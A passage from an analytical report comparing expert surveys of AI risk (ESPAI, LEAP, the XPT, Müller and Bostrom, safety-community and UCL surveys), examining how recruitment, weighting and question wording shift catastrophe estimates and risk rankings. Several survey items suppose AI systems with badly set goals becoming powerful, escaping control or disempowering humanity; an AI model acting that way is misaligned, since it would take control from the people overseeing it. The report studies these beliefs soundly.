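| Industry staff | Named contributors to leading AI models, technical staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
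| Policy specialists | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Altogether, 280 of 4,013 people (7 percent) took part, about half of ESPAI's response rate. But ESPAI asked for only 15 minutes, while LEAP asked people to complete a survey every month for at least three years.

The lists include company staff and policy specialists, two groups that lists of paper authors mostly miss. But company staff were the least likely to accept invitations. People at the leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the original invitees and only 8 percent of the respondents. Twenty of the panel's members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

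The panel includes prominent people, among them 12 from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The highly cited computer scientists who joined averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for those invited.

The institute also let invited experts recommend others, which added 172 names. It asked each invited expert to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a sensible precaution, because a referral sample can end up with only one point of view if people recommend only like-minded colleagues.

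The table's four rows don't account for 59 of the panel's 339 experts. Many of those 59 probably came through referrals. If all of them did, about a third of the people recommended took part, roughly five times the rate for people on the lists.

### Ties to effective altruism

The institute found ties to effective altruism among 14 percent of its invitees and 28 percent of its respondents.

It used a deliberately broad definition. A person counted if they or their employer had ever had funding ties to the movement, if they endorsed or identified with it, or if their work focused on AI safety or on global catastrophic or existential risks. Some of the 28 percent may therefore have little to do with the movement.

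People with such ties made up 28 percent of respondents and about 14 percent of the original invitation list. They were therefore about 2.3 times as likely to take part as people without ties (0.28/0.72 divided by 0.143/0.857). Later invitations and referrals, which the 14 percent doesn't include, may account for some of this difference.

LEAP's ratio is larger than the twofold effect that Christiano thought unlikely for ESPAI, but it doesn't prove him wrong. The ratio measures ties to a movement rather than worry about AI, and LEAP requires a much longer commitment. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $1,071,000 grant for the panel, and invitees who knew of the connection may have been keener to join. But the ratio does show that a study can recruit from neutral lists and still end up with twice the expected share of people from one movement.

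The institute corrected for this by raking, a common method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts the respondents' weights so that the weighted group matches the original list on one trait, such as age, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match closely. If ties to effective altruism were the only trait used, each expert with ties would have a weight of about 0.5, and each expert without them about 1.2.

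Raking hardly changed the results of the first three waves. The typical median didn't move, and the largest change was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts. But those waves were about AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption, and ties to effective altruism probably matter more for forecasts of catastrophe. For example, if 60 percent of the experts with ties and 20 percent of the others gave a catastrophe at least a 10 percent chance, weighting would lower the overall share from 31 to 26 percent.

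The institute also weighted the four categories equally, although policy specialists were 16 percent of the invitees and 34 percent of the respondents. Equal weighting prevents the category most willing to respond from dominating the results. The "expert" median therefore describes a hypothetical population that is one quarter economists, one quarter industry staff and so on, which is reasonable as long as readers know about the weighting.

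### Pay, dropout and comparison groups

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, which works out to about $227 an hour. There are also prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and spend about twice as long, so they earn roughly $56 an hour.

The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, then by 4 percent between the second and third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, about nine months later. The panel had 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so even if every superforecaster completed both waves, at least 60 percent of the experts who answered the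 first also answered the eighth.

The institute invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 of them (90 percent) took part. Only about one in 14 of the experts on LEAP's lists did, so LEAP's comparisons of the two groups include nearly all the superforecasters it approached but a small fraction of the experts.

The third group consists of about 1,400 members of the US public. Most had taken part in the institute's earlier projects and had been especially engaged. The institute weighted their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, education and political party, but people who volunteer for months of forecasting are unusual in ways these traits don't capture.

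| | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| How experts came in | Public calls and personal contacts, then selection among applicants | Invitations from lists, plus referrals |
| Number of experts invited | Unknown | About 4,000 from lists, plus 172 referrals |
| Experts taking part | 80, including 32 on AI | 339 in four fields |
| Ties to effective altruism | 42% had attended a meetup | 28%, on a broad definition |
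| Time expected | 36 to 48 hours over three to four months | 6 to 8 hours a year |
| Basic pay for experts | $2,000 to $10,000 in total | $2,000 a year |
| Experts who stayed | About half | At least 60% over nine months |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 60 |

LEAP's recruitment is better than the XPT's on most of these points, and its main advantage is that outsiders can check it more easily. They can calculate how much more willing one kind of expert was to take part than another, which is impossible for the XPT.

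### Did the results change?

Experts and superforecasters mostly agree in LEAP. In the first wave, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered again in the eighth wave, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. Because the same people answered both times, turnover can't explain the change, as it might explain a change between two ESPAI surveys.

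According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the XPT's experts and superforecasters also often agreed about short-term developments in AI, but they still gave very different probabilities of extinction. The later agreement therefore doesn't mean that better recruitment has removed that gap.

LEAP doesn't appear to have included a question about extinction. This may be partly because its prizes reward accuracy, and a prize can't reward an accurate forecast of extinction. The closest question, in the ninth wave (May and June 2026), was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' median forecasts for two speeds of AI progress up to 2030.

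| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' overall figures, which don't assume either speed of progress, were 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If the risk under moderate progress is between the risks under the other two speeds, their overall median for 2100 should be between 2 and 10 percent.

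On a nearly identical question about AI catastrophe by 2100, the XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12 percent and its superforecasters 2.13 percent. LEAP's experts therefore seem less worried than the XPT's AI experts were, even though AI advanced quickly in the four years between the two forecasts.

We would expect this difference if the XPT's call for people interested in existential risk had attracted unusually worried experts. But it could also arise because LEAP's experts also include economists and policy specialists, or by chance, since the XPT's median came from at most 32 people. Asking LEAP's computer scientists and industry staff the XPT's extinction question would be a much better test.

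In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Each category had only 68 to 119 people, so the analysis could have missed moderate differences. Still, the mix of professions probably has little effect on LEAP's forecasts of progress. It could matter more for forecasts of catastrophe, which require people to judge how governments and companies would respond as well as what AI will be able to do.

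Better recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the eighth wave, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Length was measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

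## How far do risk estimates differ between groups recruited in different ways?

In most comparisons between studies, both the questions and the respondents differ. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent the same short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, which makes their survey the closest thing to a controlled test of recruitment.

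### One questionnaire, four groups

Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The paper gives the mean answers.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean for existential catastrophe |
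|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

People who went to conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a person's) put the probability of catastrophe four times as high as the Greek researchers did.

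Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the general-intelligence attendees and the most cited authors would have a standard error of

20 × √(1/72 + 1/29) ≈ 4.4 points

and the actual difference is 16 points. The same calculation gives 5.4 points for the most cited authors and the Greek researchers, so the difference between 8 and 6 percent could easily be noise.

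The members of the two groups with high estimates had all chosen to attend events about the nature or future of AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted these events, so the attendees knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom describe the contrast between high and low estimates as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but that label fits badly because they also say that the vast majority of the general-intelligence attendees do technical work. The general-intelligence attendees also stood out for expecting extreme outcomes, giving a 52 percent probability to the best and worst outcomes combined, compared with 28 percent among the most cited authors.

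The pooled figure depends heavily on how many people came from each group. Weighting the group means by the number of replies gives

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17 percent

which is close to the published 18. The survey's results page on the PT-AI website gives 19 percent instead, but its five figures add up to 110, so the paper's number is the safer one.

Weighting the four groups equally lowers the mean to 14 percent. Weighting by invitations instead of replies lowers it to 12 percent, because the general-intelligence attendees were 20 percent of those invited but 42 percent of those who replied. The two groups with low estimates average 7 percent. In the paper's abstract, the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome is about one in three, and weighting by invitations would lower it to about one in four.

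None of these weights can correct for the ways people who replied may differ from those who didn't within each group. The letter to the most cited authors mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so its recipients could guess the subject more easily than ESPAI's recipients could. It also urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, still refused and called the questionnaire biased.

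To find out whether other nonrespondents thought like Dreyfus, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and urged them by personal email to respond. They compared the forecasts of the three who replied with those of the earlier respondents, and found no sign that nonrespondents expected human-level AI to arrive later. Three people are too few to establish whether nonrespondents differed, and the comparison doesn't cover their views on catastrophe.

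### Etzioni's counter-poll

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's reliance on these surveys and ran his own poll in 2016. He polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are honoured for major contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that 80 of 193 fellows (41 percent) replied.

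The poll's only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the fellows chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni's article in *MIT Technology Review* nevertheless had a subtitle saying that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

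Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. He had reached his conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom's survey had asked about harm, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

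Neither critic was neutral. Russell had long warned about advanced AI, and a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Bostrom worked, lists Allan Dafoe as a research associate. But the survey figures support their main point. The most cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and a median probability of 50 percent that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. The two surveys of eminent researchers are therefore roughly consistent on timing, and we can't tell from Etzioni's whether the fellows were less worried.

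Müller and Bostrom's pooled risk estimates lean partly on enthusiasts. The best evidence is in their own results, where the most cited authors thought catastrophe was a third as likely as attendees of the general-intelligence conferences did.

### Surveys inside the AI safety community

Some surveys recruit only people who already work on AI risk. In May 2021 a MIRI staff member sent two questions to about 117 such people. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and a research centre at Berkeley forwarded the survey to their colleagues. Forty-four people replied, or 38 percent.

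Respondents estimated how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median estimate was 20 percent for too little technical research on AI safety and 30 percent for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30 and 40 percent, respectively.

Even within this community, estimates differed by employer. On the second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80 percent, while the 22 who named another employer averaged 28 percent. Leaving out those five lowers the overall mean from 40 to about 35 percent. The organiser warned that the answers might have been affected by his reputation for pessimism and by a recent online debate in which he had defended high estimates. But respondents were less worried than he had expected. He had predicted that at least 80 percent of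 safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer above 10 percent on something close to the first question, and 58 percent did.

Another team surveyed much the same community in August 2020 and got much lower estimates. It contacted 135 researchers, and 75 replied (56 percent). Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. This is surprising because the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the estimates.

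Recruitment may explain part of the difference. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021, and the 2020 survey reached more small organisations. The answer formats also differed. People typed in a probability in 2021, but in 2020 they chose from a list with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which could have made low answers seem more normal.

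The 2026 figure of 25 percent comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. Attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34 percent. Half the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, and nobody answered below 5 percent, the median in ESPAI.

The 59 people in these results had chosen to work on such risks, received an invitation, attended, answered the survey and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The last of these selection stages could matter if people with unusual estimates were more reluctant to share them. Suppose ten more people had answered but withheld consent. The median for all 69 would be between 14 and 25 percent if those ten estimates were all below 25 percent, and between 25 and 50 percent if they were all above it.

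One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by central figures in that circle, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the event selected for such views but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them.

### The surveys side by side

The table puts these surveys next to the main studies from earlier sections. "Human-level AI" stands for each study's own definition.

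| Study | Year | How people came in | Number (response rate) | Outcome asked about | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two sets of conference attendees, a national association, most cited authors | 170 (31%) | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" long-run effect of human-level AI | 18% (mean) |
| Etzioni | 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 (41%) | Date of superintelligence | No risk question |
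| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 524 (20%) | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" long-run effect of human-level AI | 2% |
| Safety researchers | 2020 | Staff of safety organisations, independent researchers | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Safety researchers | 2021 | Staff of safety organisations and AI companies | 44 (38%) | Future drastically less valuable because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% |
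| ESPAI | 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect of human-level AI | 5% |
| NLP metasurvey | 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 (5%) | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% agreed |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Forecasting records | 89 (unknown) | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
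| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Public calls and contacts | 32 (unknown) | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT general risk experts | 2022 | Public calls and contacts | 15 (unknown) | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect of human-level AI | 5% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Guests at an event on existential risk | 59 (unknown) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

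A high response rate doesn't necessarily make a survey's answers representative of experts in general. The 2020 safety survey had the highest known response rate in the table, but it drew on one of the narrowest groups, and a narrow group that cares about the subject is easy to persuade to reply.

### What else differs besides recruitment?

In 2023, ESPAI tested the effect of wording by giving random groups of respondents different questions. About half gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median was 5 percent. A quarter were asked for the probability of this happening within 100 years, and their median was also 5 percent. The remaining quarter were asked about the same outcome arising because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10 percent.

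Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, at 10 percent rather than 5. The answers to the two questions differed less than the medians suggest. Grace and colleagues report that 47 percent of respondents gave an estimate of 10 percent or more for AI in general, compared with 51 percent for loss of control. That small increase moved the median to 10 percent because it brought the share above half.

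**Time horizon.** Limiting the question to 100 years lowered the share of ESPAI respondents who put the risk at 10 percent or more from 47 to 41 percent, but did not change the median. In the 2020 safety survey, the median was 10 percent for a catastrophe at any time and 5 percent for one within 50 years. Deadlines should matter most to people who expect AI to advance slowly. For example, some of the XPT's sceptics thought severe harm from AI was fairly likely within a thousand years but very unlikely this century. Part of the gap between superforecasters and ESPAI respondents may therefore come from the XPT's deadline of 2100.

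Survey year seems to explain little of the spread in estimates so far. ESPAI's median stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, and the safety community's medians in 2021 and 2026 were similar. But we can't compare recent figures for researchers and safety specialists without newer ESPAI results.

People who know the arguments about AI risk tend to give higher estimates. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. The effect of expertise is hard to separate from that of recruitment, because a channel that reaches safety specialists selects people who are both knowledgeable and worried. Technical prominence alone doesn't seem to raise estimates, since the most cited authors in 2013 were among the least worried.

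**Answer format.** The XPT's organisers found that college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think their respondents may be less easily swayed because of their quantitative training. Asking people to divide 100 percent between five outcomes could instead raise estimates, because someone with no firm opinion might put about 20 percent on each. The pooled means in the 2012–13 survey were fairly close to that pattern, ranging from 13 to 28 percent. In ESPAI, though, the five-outcome question and the direct question about extinction both had a median of 5 percent, so the format probably didn't raise that figure much.

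### How much of the spread comes from recruitment?

Studies with similar recruitment can still differ by a factor of two or three. Zhang's team and ESPAI surveyed authors from the same two conferences, and their medians were 2 and 5 percent. The two surveys of safety researchers had medians of 10 and 30 percent. A gap of that size between studies that recruited differently is therefore weak evidence that recruitment changed the answers.

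Larger gaps also appear when everyone answers the same question. The highest group mean in the 2012–13 survey was four times the lowest. In the XPT, the median estimate among general existential risk experts was 12.5 times the median among superforecasters.

This allows a rough division of the 66-fold gap between superforecasters and summit attendees:

0.38% × 12.5 = 4.75%, and 4.75% × 5.3 ≈ 25%

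The first step compares two groups within one tournament, so wording, deadline and year can't explain the difference between them. The second step changes the group, the question and the year at once. The whole gap is about six doublings, and the first step accounts for 3.6 of them, or 60 percent.

That share is very uncertain, because the tournament had only 15 general risk experts. The 95 percent confidence interval for their median runs from 1.9 to 14 percent, so the first step could be anywhere from two to five doublings. That step also reflects every difference between the two kinds of people, such as their knowledge and forecasting habits, as well as any effect of who agreed to take part.

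Recruitment could explain nearly all of the gap between published AI researchers and the safety community. The mean estimate was 9 percent in ESPAI 2023 and 34 percent at the summit, or 3.8 times as high. Müller and Bostrom gave every group the same questionnaire and found that general-intelligence attendees' estimates were three to four times those of the two groups with low estimates. The summit's broader question probably also widened the gap somewhat, since it covered disasters from any cause. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely.

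## Does recruitment change which AI risks come out on top?

Some surveys compare AI's risks with one another instead of estimating the probability of a disaster. Extinction does not rank first in the two largest surveys of AI researchers, even though critics accuse one of them of exaggerating the risk of extinction.

### What worried ESPAI's respondents most

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of ESPAI's respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Respondents most often chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for these five.

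| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

None of the eleven scenarios mentioned extinction. Grace and colleagues ranked them by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern". The scenario closest to extinction, in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, came seventh. One in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions came tenth. For every scenario, though, more than 30 percent of respondents thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

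This order is a problem for the critics whose case Scientific American presented. If researchers worried about runaway AI were too likely to reply, that should have pushed those two scenarios up the list, so a sample without that bias would probably have ranked them even lower. Selection is also unlikely to explain why so many respondents were concerned about false information. If fewer than half of the researchers on ESPAI's list shared that concern, those who did must have been more than six times as likely to reply as those who didn't (0.86/0.14 ≈ 6.1).

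Answers to another question also suggest that the sample wasn't full of alarmists. About 55 percent of the 671 people asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

A low rank for catastrophe is compatible with the 5 percent median for an extremely bad outcome. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Mira, the hypothetical researcher who trains language models, could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still think that deepfakes deserve more concern over the next thirty years, because they already exist. The thirty-year limit probably lowered the rank of catastrophe too, whereas the question behind the 5 percent median had no deadline.

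The choice of scenarios also affected the ranking. Respondents could add a worry of their own, but only 115 did. Even if all 115 had named extinction, they would have made up less than 9 percent of the people who saw the list.

### A survey that let researchers name their own worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk.

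The team drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It found 165,226 different authors on 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. The team chose 99,516 of these authors at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders, but offered no payment.

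This frame covers some of the people ESPAI missed. It could include a computer vision specialist who never published at ESPAI's six venues, or an engineer whose company posts papers online without submitting them to conferences. The team chose the site partly because researchers outside universities use it, but 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

The sampling frame also includes more people on the edge of the field, such as scientists who apply AI tools to other subjects and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and about 5 percent said it involved AI only slightly or not at all.

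| Step | People | Share of those emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | – |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which excluded 20 percent of completed surveys (1,058).

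The team first published its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). AI Impacts responded in its FAQ that the UCL method seemed "worse in most relevant ways" than ESPAI's. It noted that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for ESPAI, and objected that the UCL team had excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. It also found the choice of population opaque and saw no reported effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias.

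The comparison of 4 with 15 percent makes the difference look larger than it is. ESPAI's figure counts anyone who answered a single question and leaves out addresses that didn't work. The UCL figure counts only completed surveys with consent and divides by everyone on the mailing list. Dividing completed surveys by all the addresses gives

ESPAI: 2,650 ÷ 20,066 ≈ 13.2 percent

UCL: 5,318 ÷ 99,516 ≈ 5.3 percent

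ESPAI did about 2.5 times as well on this measure, instead of 3.5 times. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from old addresses. Many students who posted a paper in early 2020 had left that university by mid-2024, whereas ESPAI's invitations went to people who had published the year before. The UCL rate is also close to the 8 percent that O'Donovan and colleagues cite for a similar survey, in which Bao and colleagues wrote to AI papers' corresponding authors.

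The UCL team's 2026 paper has since described the sampling frame and explained the exclusions. AI Impacts' complaint about nonresponse is harder to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to reply, but unlike AI Impacts, they don't compare respondents with nonrespondents.

Interest in the subject may have affected who responded more than it did in ESPAI, because this survey did not offer the $50 that ESPAI paid respondents. The survey was part of a project called Public Voices in AI and included many questions about responsibility and the public's role. If researchers could tell this from the invitation, those who care about AI's effects on society could have been more likely to respond, just as critics fear that researchers who care about extinction were more likely to answer ESPAI.

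O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI, by asking researchers for the probability of extinction, treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This is a reasonable objection to quoting the 5 percent median by itself, but as a criticism of the whole survey it leaves out the eleven scenarios, where respondents ranked false information well above runaway AI.

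### What does 3 percent mean?

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 answered the open question. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", whose main dangers come from how people use it. They call the result a corrective to AI safety specialists' emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that the survey "suggests not".

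Karanam's conclusion doesn't follow, because the open question asked researchers what worried them most. Those who named another risk may also worry about extinction, so the answers don't show how many do. For example, 91 percent of the researchers didn't name misinformation, yet disinformation came out on top when the same researchers chose AI's negative effects from a list.

The sixteenth-place ranking also depends on how the team defined its categories, because several other categories contain answers that a safety specialist might count as worries about extinction or loss of control.

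| Category | Share | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People use AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it shares their interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | AI takes over and humans go extinct |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence |
| Safety | 1.6% | General-purpose AI is coming and people aren't ready to make it safe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually lose power as AI becomes more capable |

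ESPAI's direct questions covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the last category belongs with existential risk when comparing the two surveys. The five categories add up to 12 percent, which is an upper limit because one answer could count in several categories and some answers were probably about more ordinary problems.

A combined category of 12 percent would be larger than any single one in the UCL ranking, but a fair comparison would merge other related categories too. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so a broad category for harmful uses would be about twice as large. It would also include some catastrophes, since a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would probably be counted under malicious use.

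Chance can also affect the ranking. With 3,718 answers, a share of 4 percent has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Eight categories, including existential risk, each received between 3.4 and 4.0 percent of the answers, so we can conclude very little from their order.

Even the generous count puts existential risk at only 12 percent of answers, so none of this makes it the typical researcher's main worry. Nonresponse would have to be extremely selective to hide a majority, and quite selective to hide even a much smaller share. For the true share to be 10 percent instead of 3.4, researchers who worried most about existential risk would have to have been less than a third as likely to answer as everyone else.

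### The same people, asked in different ways

The UCL survey allows a comparison of how the same respondents answer different questions. The team took its list of negative effects from a survey of the British public. The respondents' top three choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

Privacy and training data almost disappeared from the open answers, accounting for 4.0 percent and 1.1 percent. Security risks accounted for 1.2 percent and fraud for 0.9 percent, although some answers about cybercrime were probably counted under malicious use. Recruitment can't explain the differences between the list and the open answers, because both came from the same sample. People can select many items from a list, including ones they would never have thought of, but they have to choose when an open question asks for one worry.

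ESPAI contains a similar contrast. Grace and colleagues summarised a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system may do exactly what it was asked and still miss what people wanted. Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

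Surveys get even higher figures when they ask experts whether they agree with a ready-made statement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78 percent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A researcher can easily agree with that while worrying more about something else. Recruitment may also have raised the figure, since the consent form told people that the survey would test their familiarity with AI safety concepts.

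Extinction seems much more prominent in ESPAI than in the UCL survey. In ESPAI, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance (odds of 0.61), while in the UCL survey, 3.4 percent named existential risk (odds of 0.035). Suppose that recruitment alone explained this difference, and that everyone who gave at least a 10 percent chance would also have named extinction as their greatest worry. The odds of finding such a person would then have been about 17 times as high in the ESPAI sample as in the UCL sample.

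That is far more than the threefold difference in reply rates that Christiano called implausibly large. It is much more plausible that many people who see a 10 percent chance of disaster worry more about something else. If the two samples held the same views, only about one in eleven of the people who put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more (3.4/38) named existential risk when they had to choose one worry. Using the generous count of 12 percent instead of 3.4, the share is still less than one in three.

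Question format probably explains most of the contrast between these two surveys. Both recruited from long lists of authors, and in both, respondents put false information first when given a list of risks.

### Where recruitment does change the order

Recruitment can still change a ranking when different kinds of researchers have different worries. In the UCL survey, about half the respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. Only 2 percent of them worried most about hype, compared with 10 percent of the other respondents.

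Hype came seventh overall, with 5.1 percent. In a sample with three AGI sceptics for every believer, its share would have been

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 percent

which would have put it fourth if nothing else had changed. In a sample of believers only, it would have fallen out of the top twenty. A survey that recruits at a conference on AGI and one that recruits through a network of sceptical academics could therefore disagree sharply about whether hype is a serious problem.

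The share of people who worry most about existential risk or alignment varies less with this trait. It was about 5 percent among the believers and 1 percent among the non-believers, so even a sample made up entirely of believers would have given only about 5 percent. To get a much higher share, organisers would have to recruit on a trait more closely tied to that worry, as an event for people who work on existential risk does.

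Gender affects the ranking too. Bias was the top worry for 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men, but women made up only 18 percent of respondents. With equal numbers of women and men, bias would have been the top worry for about 6 percent of respondents and moved from eighth place to fifth, again assuming the other shares stayed the same.

Respondents' employers seem to matter less. People at companies named hype more often than others did (7 percent compared with 4) and jobs slightly more often (9 percent compared with 7). A sample with equal numbers from companies and elsewhere would have put hype at about 5.5 percent, close to the actual figure. The environment, at the bottom of the list, is an exception. About 2 percent of people at universities named it, and almost nobody at companies did.

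The balance between hope and worry looks fairly similar across different lists of experts. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and in ESPAI, 68 percent thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Pew's 1,013 experts, recruited through conference programmes, were more optimistic than the public, though O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

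### Panels chosen to rank risks

Some studies that rank risks use smaller panels. A common method is the Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can usually revise their answers after seeing a summary of what the others said. Organisers tend to choose panellists for their expertise, so the panels are usually purposive samples.

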